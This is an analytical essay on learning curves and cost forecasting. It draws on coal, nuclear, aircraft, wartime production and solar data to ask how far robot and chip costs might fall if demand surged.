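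Price per kilogram also leaves out how long the machine lasts. A car that covers 150,000 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour runs for 5,000 hours. A robot that runs 24 hours a day reaches 5,000 hours in seven months. If its joints are no more durable than a car's parts, its owner will have to replace many of them every year.

Estimates of upkeep differ widely. Todd assumes a three-year life and yearly maintenance equal to 33% of the purchase price. A critic in the LessWrong discussion calculated that a car driven 20 hours a day would need about 22 times as much maintenance as an average one, or perhaps 220% of its price each year. *Humanoid Robots*, an essay on the website of the robotics company Robust.AI, allows $4,000 a year, including revenue lost during repairs, for a $60,000 robot serviced twice a year. Applied to cheaper robots that run continuously for three years, these assumptions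 give the following costs per hour, before electricity:

| Yearly upkeep | $1,200 robot | $6,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| 33% of purchase price | $0.09 | $0.46 |
| 220% of purchase price | $0.35 | $1.74 |
| $4,000, whatever the robot cost | $0.50 | $0.68 |

If upkeep is a fixed $4,000, a robot that costs five times as much to buy is only 36% more expensive to run. Half of that $4,000 is shipping and repair work, at about $1,000 a visit, so an owner might replace a $1,200 robot instead of repairing it but would usually repair a $6,000 one.

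## Why do some curves flatten or reverse?

A cost curve flattens when part of the cost doesn't fall with experience, and it reverses when something adds cost faster than experience removes it. Coal plants, nuclear reactors and airliners have at times become more expensive while their cumulative production was rising.

Published learning rates understate how often curves flatten or reverse. Yeh and Rubin (2011), in *Uncertainties in Technology Experience Curves for Energy-Economic Models*, note that Dutton and Thomas's 1984 survey of learning rates left out studies in which prices rose. Technologies that never reached production have no curve, a gap that participants discussed at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Uses and Abuses of Learning, Experience, and Knowledge Curves*.

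### Adding a floor to the formula

The simplest way to describe a flattening curve is to add a constant to Wright's law:

c = f + a·x^(−b)

Here f is the cost floor, and only the second term falls as cumulative production grows. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 today, of which $10,000 never falls and the other $40,000 has a learning rate of 20%.

| Further doublings | Cost with the floor | 20% on everything, no floor | 15.2% on everything, no floor |
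|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 | $42,000 | $40,000 | $42,400 |
| 2 | $35,600 | $32,000 | $35,900 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $25,600 | $30,500 |
| 5 | $23,100 | $16,400 | $21,900 |
| 10 | $14,300 | $5,400 | $9,600 |

After ten doublings the robot costs $14,300, compared with $5,400 if there were no floor. An analyst with data from only the first three doublings would be unlikely to notice the floor, because a plain Wright's law curve with a learning rate of 15.2% matches those costs to within 1%, and real prices vary by much more than that. Extending that curve to ten doublings gives a cost a third too low.

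If the cost of a product has a floor f, each doubling of cumulative production lowers its current cost c by a percentage equal to the learning rate of the part above the floor times (1 − f/c). In this example, that percentage starts at 16% and drops to 6% by the time the robot costs $14,300.

Some curves level off. Yeh and Rubin describe Harold Asher's study of nine fighter aircraft, in which learning began to slow after about 125 units. Extending the curve from 100 aircraft to 1,000 gave an error of about 25%. Boeing found that the cost of its small L-15 airplane stopped falling, and blamed the limits of its workers' tools. That kind of cost floor lasts only until the company buys better tools, but one set by raw materials can last as long as the product does.

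### Coal power

*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reconstructs the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006 and splits it into fuel, the cost of the plant, and operation and maintenance. The fuel cost of a unit of electricity is the delivered price of coal divided by the coal's energy content and by the plant's efficiency, so it can fall even if coal doesn't get cheaper.

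Coal power became 90% cheaper between 1902 and 1970, after inflation. Better efficiency accounted for 55% of the fall. Early plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity, and by 1960 the average was about a third. Running plants for more hours contributed another 26% of the fall, and cheaper construction 12%.

Average efficiency in the United States then stopped improving, which left the price of coal as the main influence on fuel costs. That price had fluctuated for 130 years without a trend, and statistical tests could not distinguish it from a random walk. McNerney and colleagues argue that this is normal for a traded commodity, because if traders could foresee a large change in the price, they would act on it and the price would move at once.

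Plant construction costs initially behaved more like those of a manufactured product, falling by about four-fifths per kilowatt between 1908 and 1970, but they then doubled by 1987. New pollution rules were one cause, though sulphur scrubbers added only about 15% to the cost of a plant and cooling towers about 6%. Plants also got smaller and took longer to build, and much of the increase remains unexplained.

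Even if construction costs started falling again, the price of coal, which McNerney and colleagues call a "fluctuating floor", would limit the savings. Since the mid-1980s, fuel and plant costs have been about equal, so eliminating plant costs would cut the cost of coal power by less than half.

### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear power is the best-known case of costs that rose with experience. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, found that costs in seven countries fell rapidly until the late 1960s and 1970s, then rose just as rapidly.

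Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues estimated a learning rate of −115% from 107 US nuclear plants, meaning that the cost per kilowatt was multiplied by 2.15 with each doubling of cumulative capacity (*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, 2020). This average could hide falling costs for individual designs, so they looked separately at the four standard designs that American utilities had built most. Costs rose for all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

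Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the cost increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than from the reactor hardware. Work on site also slowed. Interviews with construction workers suggested that they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials, or because another crew was in the way.

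Eash-Gates and colleagues then examined the containment building that surrounds the reactor. The building's cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety inspections and procedures that interfered with construction, about 30% to research and redesign, and about 40% to other declines in performance on site. These shares depend on judgement, since safety also influenced the redesign. Regulation seems to have been a large cause of the increase, but not the only one.

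Costs also rose in France, although it had better conditions for learning, with one national utility and large orders of similar reactors. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, estimated that the last of France's 58 reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the first, after inflation. Average construction time doubled from 63 to 126 months. Grubler mainly blames the move from a proven American design to larger and increasingly French ones.

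He had no cost data for individual reactors and had to infer their costs from yearly spending. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* later used figures from France's national audit office and found that earlier studies had overestimated the increase. It also found that reactors of the same size and type got cheaper as France built more of them. Repetition probably lowered costs in France, but each new design more than cancelled the saving.

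Researchers dispute how far this applies to other countries. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. It reports much milder cost increases outside the United States, and some declines, and concludes that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend". Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (*A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, 2016) accused Lovering and colleagues of choosing their data selectively and of using overnight costs, which leave out interest during construction.

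Leaving out interest hides the cost of delay. If a builder spends money evenly and borrows at 7%, interest adds about 19% to the cost of a plant that takes five years and 43% to one that takes ten. Lovering and colleagues' main point still holds, because the record does differ between countries. But even by their account, building more reactors did not reliably make them cheaper.

### When the product changes

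Ford's Model T followed Wright's law closely for most of its production run. Commoncog's *Ford* gives an average list price of $3,300 in 1909 and $950 in 1922, both in 1958 dollars, while yearly output grew from 18,000 cars to 1.3 million. Ford had made about 6.4 million cars by then, which is roughly 8.5 doublings of cumulative output, so the price fell by about 14% per doubling.

Ford achieved this by standardising the car and filling its factories with machines that could make little else. During the 1920s, buyers increasingly wanted closed, more comfortable cars, which General Motors offered in new versions every year. Ford stopped making the Model T in 1927 and had to close its main factory for months to prepare for the Model A. In *Limits of the learning curve* (1974), William Abernathy and Kenneth Wayne argued that Ford's pursuit of lower costs had made it less able to change its product.

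The Model T's cost curve ended without reversing, and Ford's next car was better and more expensive. McNerney and colleagues conclude that extrapolations of a cost curve may hold only while the product has to meet the same performance criteria.

Higher standards can also raise costs at the beginning of a curve. Early sulphur scrubbers for coal plants were unreliable, and Yeh and Rubin report that their cost rose as much as fivefold as engineers redesigned them to work properly. It began to fall only in the 1980s, after about a decade of experience. The early cost estimates were for scrubbers that didn't yet do their job, and the same could be true of estimates for some of today's humanoid robots.

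### Lost experience

A learning curve can reverse when a company loses knowledge, even though its cumulative production never falls. Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner became cheaper to build between 1972 and 1975. After Lockheed cut production in late 1975, the cost rose until it exceeded the selling price. The company had laid off many experienced workers, and when output recovered it was short of skilled people and parts.

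In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), the economist C. Lanier Benkard estimated from Lockheed's production records that the company lost about 4% of its experience each month, or 39% a year. Only part of what it had learned from the original airliner carried over to a later version.

If E is a company's useful experience and q its monthly output, this gives

E next month = 0.96·E + q

At steady output, experience stops growing when the monthly loss equals the monthly gain, so 0.04·E = q and E = 25q. However long the factory runs, its useful experience never exceeds about two years' output, and its cost levels off. If output then halves for good, useful experience eventually halves too, and at a 20% learning rate the cost rises by 25%.

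Few factories will lose knowledge as fast as Lockheed did. In the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied, most of the knowledge stayed in the plant rather than with its workers, which should make layoffs less harmful. Interruptions don't always involve layoffs. Hirschmann (1964) observed that changing models or moving to another site could raise an aircraft maker's costs again mid-contract.

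### Parts that learn at different rates

A curve can flatten even if every part of the product keeps getting cheaper. Electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, are an example. Atouife and Jenkins divide the cost of an electrolyser project into three parts: the stack, where the reaction takes place; supporting equipment such as compressors and tanks; and engineering and construction.

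Atouife and Jenkins expect the factory-made part of an electrolyser, the stack, to get cheaper faster than the rest, as with solar power. They assume a learning rate of 20% for stacks and 10% for everything else, based on other technologies, because electrolysers are too new to have reliable rates of their own.

Suppose a project costs $1,000 per kilowatt, of which $400 is the stack.

| Doublings | Stack | Everything else | Total | Fall in total at the next doubling |
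|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400 | $600 | $1,000 | 14.0% |
| 5 | $131 | $354 | $485 | 12.7% |
| 10 | $43 | $209 | $252 | 11.7% |

The slower parts make up a growing share of the cost, so the overall learning rate gradually falls towards 10%. Doublings may also happen at different times for different parts. If construction skills are local, a country with few projects benefits little from those built elsewhere.

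The starting total also matters. Only about 1 gigawatt of PEM stacks has been produced, compared with about 24 gigawatts of all types combined. Atouife and Jenkins calculate that, at the same learning rate, cutting the cost of PEM stacks from $600 to $300 per kilowatt would take about $3 billion of purchases if their cost falls only with PEM production, but $60 billion if all types share one curve.

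### Chips and robots

| Cause | Example | Where it could affect chips or robots | What better design can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | Coal | Metals and magnets in robots | Use less, or use something cheaper |
| Rising standards | Pollution controls, reactor safety | Robots that work near people | Lower the cost of compliance, but rarely remove it |
| Site-built work | Containment buildings | Fabs, data centres, robot installation | Move work into factories |
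| Design change | Model T, French reactors | New chip nodes and robot models | Keep parts and tools in common |
| Forgetting | L-1011 | Any factory after a boom ends | Little; training and good records help more |
| Scarce inputs | Polysilicon, lithium | Memory chips, reducers, rare-earth metals | Substitute another input |

Raw materials are a smaller obstacle for robots than they were for coal power. Even at $10 per kilogram, the materials in a 60 kg humanoid would cost $600, a tenth of the $6,000 such a robot might cost in mass production. Most of the $10,000 floor in the earlier example would have to come from something else, such as parts that are hard to make or safety equipment. Chips contain very little material, so the growing difficulty of each new node better explains why cost per transistor stopped falling.

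Safety rules could raise the cost of robots as they move from fenced-off areas into homes and shops. A humanoid that may fall on someone needs more sensors, testing and backup systems than a robot behind a fence. Designers can make it lighter, which reduces the danger and some of the cost, but it must still meet the safety rules.

Site-built work is more likely to affect the factories than the chips and robots they make. Most of a fab's cost is equipment, which suppliers build in their own factories, but the building takes years to construct. Moving more of the construction into factories doesn't always help. The American reactors in Eash-Gates and colleagues' study used prefabricated steel and concrete modules, yet productivity on site did not improve, partly because workers still had to weld and connect the modules. Eash-Gates and colleagues estimate that automation and better management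 could cut the cost of a containment building by about a third, which would still leave it more expensive than in 1976.

Shortages can raise costs for a while, but high prices encourage new supply, as happened with polysilicon and lithium. How long a shortage lasts depends on how quickly producers can expand. A robot maker that can't get enough strain wave reducers may be able to redesign some joints to use planetary gears, which is often faster than waiting for a new reducer factory.

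## Would a surge in demand speed up learning?

A surge in demand would probably make costs fall faster, but by less than a learning curve fitted to past data implies. The best evidence comes from American arms production in the Second World War, when orders depended more on the fighting than on prices. More than half of the fall in unit costs seems to have come with time rather than with production experience.

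### Three different claims

People can mean different things when they say that a demand shock would speed up learning. Suppose a product costs $100 and has a learning rate of 20%.

| Claim | Example | Cost after two doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Faster movement along the same curve | The two doublings take two years instead of six | $64 |
| A steeper curve | The learning rate rises to 25% | $56 |
| A downward shift | A new method cuts the cost by 10% at every level of cumulative production | $58 |

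If a surge in demand only speeds up movement along the learning curve, the product gets cheaper sooner, but the millionth unit costs the same as it would have without the surge. If the surge makes the curve steeper, the extra saving grows with each doubling of cumulative output. If it shifts the curve down, every later unit is cheaper by the same percentage. A surge can also shift the curve up, for example if a rushed factory has to pay for overtime and scarce parts.

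Even the claim of faster movement is true only if production, and not just the passage of time, causes costs to fall.

### How progress over time can look like learning

Sahal showed in 1979 that Wright's law and Moore's law fit the same data when cost and production both change at steady rates. The economist William Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, added the effect of prices on sales and worked out how wrong the measured exponent would be. His model has three steps:

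1. Cost and price fall at the rate p = h + b·g. Here h is the rate of exogenous progress, b is the true experience exponent and g is the growth rate of cumulative production.
2. Output grows at the rate g = ε·p + z. The price elasticity ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, and z is the growth in demand that would happen at a constant price.
3. An analyst who plots cost against cumulative production measures the exponent β = p/g. Solving the two equations gives β = (h + b·z)/(ε·h + z).

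Suppose that exogenous progress lowers the cost by 1% a year, that demand would grow by 4% a year at a constant price, and that the price elasticity of demand is 1. Suppose also that the firm learns nothing from production, so b = 0. The price falls by 1% a year, which raises sales growth from 4% to 5%. The analyst measures an exponent of 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, or a learning rate of 13%, although extra orders would not lower the cost at all. If the true exponent is 0.25, the analyst measures 0.4 and reports a learning rate of 24% instead of 16%.

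The size of the error is

β − b = h·(1 − ε·b)/(ε·h + z)

If there is any exogenous progress, the measured exponent is too high whenever ε·b is below 1. With a true exponent of 0.25, this is the case for any elasticity below 4, which includes most products. Nordhaus's working paper reverses the condition to ε·b above 1, but his examples and conclusion are correct. If ε·b were above 1, every price cut would raise sales enough to cause an even larger price cut, and steady growth would be impossible.

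Including time in the statistical analysis along with cumulative production is an unreliable remedy when both rise steadily, because the calculation can't separate their effects. When Nordhaus tried it on productivity data for American business from 1948 to 2007, the estimated exponent was 0.278 without a time trend and 2.149 with one. The higher exponent means that each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by 77%, which could fit the data only if costs would otherwise have risen by several percent a year. He then made both estimates for each of 34 industries and found almost no correlation between them.

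A government that mistakes exogenous progress for learning could spend far too much on early orders, because each extra unit would appear to lower the cost of every later one. Nordhaus calculates that, with an exponent of 0.2 and a discount rate of 5%, this mistake would understate the true cost of an extra unit by 39–51%.

### American war production

To separate the effect of experience from that of time, researchers need a product whose output changed for reasons other than its price, and preferably didn't grow steadily. Lafond and colleagues found hundreds of such products from the Second World War for their study *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* The American armed forces ordered what the fighting required, and a War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942.

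Wartime output also rose and then fell, so cumulative production did not grow steadily over time. Ford, for example, was building 400 M-20 armoured cars a month by September 1943 and far fewer by the following spring, yet the labour needed per car kept falling. That fits Wright's law, since cumulative production was still growing, but economies of scale cannot easily explain it.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of data:

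- monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series covering aircraft, ships and vehicles, some of them from Ford's archives
- unit costs early and late in the war for 523 military products, from a formerly classified handbook that one of the researchers found in the US National Archives
- indices of contract prices for branches of the War Department between 1942 and 1945

They then estimated how much of the fall in each went with cumulative production and how much went with time alone.

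| Data | Learning rate if time is ignored | Learning rate if time is included | Monthly fall due to time | Share of total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

Labour hours fell by almost 7% a month, while unit costs and contract prices fell by less than 1%. Most of the labour data come from aircraft plants, which improved unusually fast, and new machinery may have replaced some of the workers. Unit costs and contract prices are therefore a better guide to what a buyer would pay, and time accounts for more than half of the decline in both. In the version of the study published in 2022, Lafond and colleagues conclude that exogenous progress and experience contributed roughly equally.

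These shares are averages over very different products. Some became much cheaper as production accumulated, others became hardly any cheaper, and the price of ordinary army supplies such as clothing went up.

The result for contract prices is fragile because it depends on only seven branches. When Lafond and colleagues let each branch have its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, though the margin of error was too wide to rule out their original estimate. They also had to estimate how much of each product factories had made before the war. Changing those estimates often increases the share attributed to time, up to about 70%.

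Other features of the war could have hidden part of the effect of demand. Many contracts reimbursed a manufacturer's costs, or allowed the government to renegotiate the price afterwards, so firms had little reason to cut costs except the hope of further orders. The time trend may also include more than ordinary technical progress, since a fall of 2.2% a month in labour hours compounds to 23% a year, far faster than is usual in peacetime industry. If some of that fall happened because the whole economy was mobilising and factories were copying each other's methods, demand caused part of what the analysis attributes to time. Lafond and colleagues checked for this by adding total war production to their analysis, but found no consistent effect.

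### Aircraft plants near capacity

War planners gave some weight to efficiency, because they preferred to order from plants that could deliver. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) shows that the production lines that had built the most aircraft by May 1945 had already been more productive 16 months earlier. Some plants may therefore have built more aircraft because they were already efficient, rather than learning to be efficient through production.

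Ilzetzki avoided the problem by separating the choice of plant from the choice of aircraft. Officials might choose one fighter plant over another because it was more efficient, but the choice between fighters and bombers depended on the war. In August 1943, for instance, the United States lost 60 of the 376 bombers it sent to attack Schweinfurt, a German city beyond the range of its fighters. After that, the air force insisted on fighter escorts for its bombers, a decision that had nothing to do with the productivity of any particular fighter plant.

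His data cover 61 plants and 204 production lines, where a line means one aircraft model at one plant. The method works as follows:

1. For each line and month, add up the output of the same broad type of aircraft, such as fighters or bombers, at all the other plants.
2. Use this total to predict the line's own output. Economists call such a total an instrument, meaning a variable that shifts demand for a plant's aircraft but doesn't depend on the plant's own productivity.
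3. Compare how productivity changed over the following year on lines with higher and lower predicted output.

Each extra 1% of demand raised output per hour of labour by about a third of 1% within twelve months. Output relative to labour and factory space combined rose by a similar amount, so the plants were not just using more floor space per worker. If the same relationship held for large changes, doubling demand would raise output per hour by 26% and cut the labour needed for each aircraft by 21%.

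That resembles Wright's 20%, but it describes a response to current demand rather than to cumulative production. When Ilzetzki held current output constant, the effect of cumulative production soon faded. He cautions that the two are hard to separate, because lines with high current output usually had high cumulative output too. If the gain depends on current demand, some of it could disappear when orders fall.

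The gains were larger in plants that were already busy. Ilzetzki compared plants that had used more of their capacity at the start of the war, mainly by running more shifts, with plants that had used less. For the same rise in demand, the busy plants gained about 60% more output per hour and twice as much output relative to labour and factory space combined. A plant that already runs its machines day and night can't meet new orders by adding a shift, so it has to find a better method.

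To meet demand, the busy plants more often replaced hand-building with production lines, and within six months of a rise in demand they had moved about 10% of their production hours to outside plants. They also kept absenteeism from rising as much as it did elsewhere. The gains did not come from running machines longer, because the typical plant became more productive after 1942 while using less of its capacity. Some of the benefits may have lasted, since busy plants that built many aircraft also patented more in the decade after the war.

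This is the best evidence that demand can do more than move a factory along its existing learning curve. Whether it applies to an AI boom depends on the product. Aircraft makers in 1940 built each plane largely by hand, much as some robot makers do today, so they could still gain a lot by adopting mass production. Chip fabs have already made that change and run highly automated lines around the clock. Ilzetzki measured productivity, which is only one factor in cost. Wages are another, and the wartime government controlled them. In a modern boom, firms competing for the same engineers would bid up their pay.

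### Liberty ships and the B-17

Thompson found that new equipment explains much of the Liberty shipyards' progress, which is another reason for caution. A surge can pay for such equipment, but the cost of the equipment offsets part of the saving in labour. If new machines save $200 of labour per unit and add $150 of capital cost, the unit is only $50 cheaper. This objection is weaker for aircraft, because Ilzetzki's results hardly changed when he accounted for each plant's spending on equipment.

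Mishina raises a different problem in his study of Boeing's B-17 plant. Boeing had equipped the plant to build 75 bombers a month, but it built 362 in March 1944 with little further investment in capacity and with workers who were mostly new to factory work. Managers divided the assembly into smaller sections so that more crews could work on the same airplane at once, and they reduced the time workers spent waiting for parts or adjusting parts that fit badly. The average time a bomber spent in the plant fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944.

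Mishina compared three measures of the plant's experience: time since production started, cumulative production, and the highest monthly output so far. The highest monthly output explained labour hours best, and once he included it, cumulative production had no significant effect. Each doubling of the highest monthly output cut labour hours by about 31%, with current output and capital per hour of labour held constant.

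Mishina calls this "learning by stretching". In his account, the plant learned when it had to produce more than ever before, and learned little from repeating what it could already do. His rule and Wright's law both predict that costs fall while output is growing, but they differ after a surge, once output stops growing. Suppose a factory doubles its monthly output and then stays at the new level for ten years. Wright's law predicts that its costs will keep falling, though more and more slowly, while Mishina's rule predicts that they will level off as soon as output does.

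Mishina's evidence comes from a single plant and depends heavily on the period in 1944 when Boeing cut output and labour hours per bomber rose. Boeing was converting the plant to build the larger B-29 at the time, which could have disrupted the remaining B-17 work. Lafond and colleagues report that his result does not hold in general across their much larger set of products. For example, labour hours for the M-20 armoured car kept falling after its output had peaked.

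### What a surge would do to costs

If an industry's output has grown by 25% a year for a long time while its unit cost has fallen by 6.9% a year, an analyst would calculate a learning rate of 20%. If a demand shock then makes output double every year, and experience explains the entire earlier decline in cost, costs will fall by 20% a year once cumulative production is also doubling every year.

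Now suppose that half of the earlier decline was exogenous:

1. A learning rate of 20% means an exponent of 0.322. With growth of 25% a year, the logarithm of the cost was falling by 0.322 × ln 1.25 = 0.072 a year.
2. Half of this, 0.036 a year, comes with time and continues at the same pace.
3. The other half came from experience, so the true exponent is 0.161.
4. With a doubling every year, the logarithm of the cost falls by 0.036 + 0.161 × ln 2 = 0.148 a year. Each year the cost is multiplied by e^(−0.148) = 0.86, so it falls by 14%.

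The table repeats the calculation for other shares, including ones close to those found in the war data.

| Share of earlier decline that was exogenous | True learning rate | Yearly fall once cumulative production doubles every year | Cost after the first five years, starting from $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | $43 |
| 33% | 14% | 16% | $51 |
| 50% | 11% | 14% | $55 |
| 60% | 9% | 12% | $58 |
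| All | 0% | 7% | $70 |

Without a surge, the cost after five years would be $70 in every case. If half of the earlier decline was exogenous, the surge would lower it by another $15, compared with the $27 the fitted learning curve predicts.

The five-year costs are higher than one would expect from the yearly rates because cumulative production at first grows more slowly than output. An industry that has long grown by 25% a year has made, in total, about five times its current yearly output. If it doubles its output next year, the total rises from five to seven times the current yearly output, or by 40%. In the case where half of the decline was exogenous, the yearly fall in cost is 9% in the first year of the surge and 10% in the second, and does not reach 13% until the fifth.

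Older industries respond even more slowly. Output of robotic arms has been growing by about 9% a year, and an industry with that history has made about twelve times its current annual output. If it doubled its output, cumulative production would grow by only 17% in the first year. Even if experience accounted for all of the fall in costs and the learning rate were 20%, that would lower the cost by 5%.

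A surge also lowers the measured learning rate, as in the earlier example of a robot with inherited parts. In the case where half of the earlier decline was exogenous, the measured rate drops from 20% to 14%, even though costs fall twice as fast as before.

### Delays and scarce inputs

Factories can't double their output as soon as orders double. In Ilzetzki's data, spending on aircraft plants produced usable floor space about nine months later. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes 6–9 months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes 6–10 months.

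A year's delay makes a fairly small difference in the example. If output grows by 25% for one more year before it starts doubling, the cost after five years is $59 instead of $55.

Scarce inputs can be a bigger problem. In the same example, the first two years of the surge lower the cost from $100 to $82. If one input accounts for $20 of the original $100 and its price doubles, the increase cancels that saving. Memory chips are one such input for AI accelerators. Reducers could be another for humanoid robots, although Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could plausibly raise reducer output 10–30 times by 2030.

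Denain and Rivière collected cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a manufactured product. These cases give some idea of how fast output can grow under pressure. A multiplier of 1.25 means that output grew by 25% a year. FPV drones are small drones that a pilot steers through a video link.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
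| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

In the cases that Denain and Rivière consider most comparable to robots, the demand shock raised the yearly multiplier by a factor of 1.4–2.2. Rubber and FPV drones fall outside that range. In the example above, the multiplier rises from 1.25 to 2, a factor of 1.6, which is ordinary by wartime standards. If the same range applied to robots, output of quadrupeds could double every 5–8 months, and output of established products such as arms every 10–16 months.

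These figures show how quickly cumulative production could grow, but they don't measure cost. A government that will pay almost any price can get many more tanks or shells without any of them becoming cheaper, so a factor of 1.4–2.2 in the growth of output doesn't imply a similar speed-up in learning.

Wartime output also dropped sharply when the orders stopped. A robot maker that expects its boom to end the same way has less reason to pay for new tools and research. If the boom does end, the company may also forget part of what it learned, as Lockheed did with the TriStar.

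## How well do experience curves predict future costs?

In tests on products whose output grew fairly steadily, experience curve forecasts of costs ten years ahead were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. That makes the curves useful for ordinary planning. The tests are much weaker evidence of how well the curves would work for an industry whose growth suddenly becomes many times faster, because hardly any of the products tested went through such a change.

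### Rival formulas and old data

Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas on their 62 technologies, using yearly records 10 to 39 years long. Besides Wright's law and Moore's law, they tried a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay, a formula that uses only annual production, and two that combine cumulative production with either annual production or time. They tested the formulas by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from a past date and checking them against what happened next:

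1. Pick a past year and fit each formula to the data before it.
2. Use the fitted formula to forecast the cost in every later year of the record.
3. Compare each forecast with the actual cost on a logarithmic scale, so that a forecast of twice the true cost counts as much as a forecast of half.
4. Repeat this for other starting years and for every product.

This produced 37,745 errors. The square root of the error grew roughly in a straight line with the forecasting horizon:

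√|log₁₀(actual cost ÷ forecast cost)| ≈ 0.17 + 0.025 × years ahead

The two numbers differ slightly between formulas. Ten years ahead, the right-hand side is 0.42. Its square is 0.176, and 10^0.176 is 1.5.

| Years ahead | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 | a factor of 1.09 |
| 5 | a factor of 1.2 |
| 10 | a factor of 1.5 |
| 20 | a factor of 2.8 |

Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, though Moore's law was nearly as accurate. The formula that used only annual production was worse over short horizons, which suggests that cumulative production carries some extra information. The formula that combined cumulative production with time fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison.

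Forecast accuracy depended about ten times as much on the product as on the formula. Beer, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. Aluminium's cost fell by only about 1.5% a year in the data, so even a forecast of no change would have been fairly accurate.

These tests also make Wright's law look more useful than it would have been at the time, because they use the actual production figures for later years. A forecaster has to guess future production too, whereas a forecast from Moore's law requires only the date.

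### Forecasting a range

A single line on a chart gives no idea of how wrong it might be. In their study of 51 products, Lafond and colleagues turned Wright's law into a method for forecasting a range. They assume that each year's change in cost has two parts:

change in log cost = −b × (change in log cumulative production) + random shock

The shocks add up. If a shortage raises the cost by 10% this year, the forecast for later years starts from the higher cost and doesn't assume a return to the old line. Forecasts made this way can be wrong because of future shocks, and because the forecaster has only an estimate of the exponent b. If cumulative production keeps growing at its past rate, the variance of the forecast's logarithm is approximately

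V = σ² × (1 + ρ)²/(1 + ρ²) × (τ + τ²/(T − 1))

Here σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and T is the number of years of data. The number ρ (rho) measures how much of one year's shock carries over into the next, and Lafond and colleagues use 0.19 for every product. In the last bracket, τ comes from future shocks and τ²/(T − 1) comes from uncertainty about the exponent. The second term grows faster with τ, and the two are equal when τ is T − 1, the number of yearly changes in the data.

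Their main example is solar modules, with 41 years of prices. The exponent is 0.380, which is a learning rate of 23%. Cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year in logarithms, so it doubled about every 2.2 years, and σ was 0.145. For ten years ahead:

1. The central forecast changes the log price by −0.380 × 0.318 × 10 = −1.21. A module that costs $1.00 today would cost e^(−1.21) = $0.30.
2. The variance is 0.145² × 1.37 × (10 + 100/40) = 0.36, so the standard deviation is 0.60.
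3. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way. That is 1.17 in logarithms, or a factor of 3.2.
4. The range therefore runs from $0.09 to $0.97.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.55 | $0.25–1.20 |
| 10 | $0.30 | $0.09–0.97 |
| 20 | $0.09 | $0.01–0.55 |

Solar modules have one of the best records of any product, yet the ten-year forecast range includes the possibility that their price will barely fall. Lafond and colleagues tested the method on past data, using only six years at a time to forecast up to 20 years ahead. The errors were about as large as the formula predicts.

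### Experts and models

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) found that versions of Wright's and Moore's laws predicted the costs of six energy technologies better than experts did. The study took forecasts that experts had given in earlier surveys, used the laws to make its own forecasts from data available in the past, and compared both with actual costs in 2019.

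The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, a research centre involved in the work, reports that the models' central forecasts were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The experts seem to have been overconfident, and their ranges for 2030 were also generally narrower than the models'.

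Both methods were too pessimistic for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector at once. If so, the six results are closer to one observation than to six independent ones, and they don't show that experience curves are usually too pessimistic. The test also covered at most ten years.

Experts revise their forecasts as costs fall. According to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, specialists surveyed in 2020 expected wind power in 2050 to cost about half what respondents to a similar survey had predicted five years earlier.

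### Energy forecasts and prices since

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, applied Lafond and colleagues' method to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers. They compared the method's record with that of the large energy models that inform climate policy. Those models had produced 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, to about 20% of their 2010 level, whereas the average projection implied 77%.

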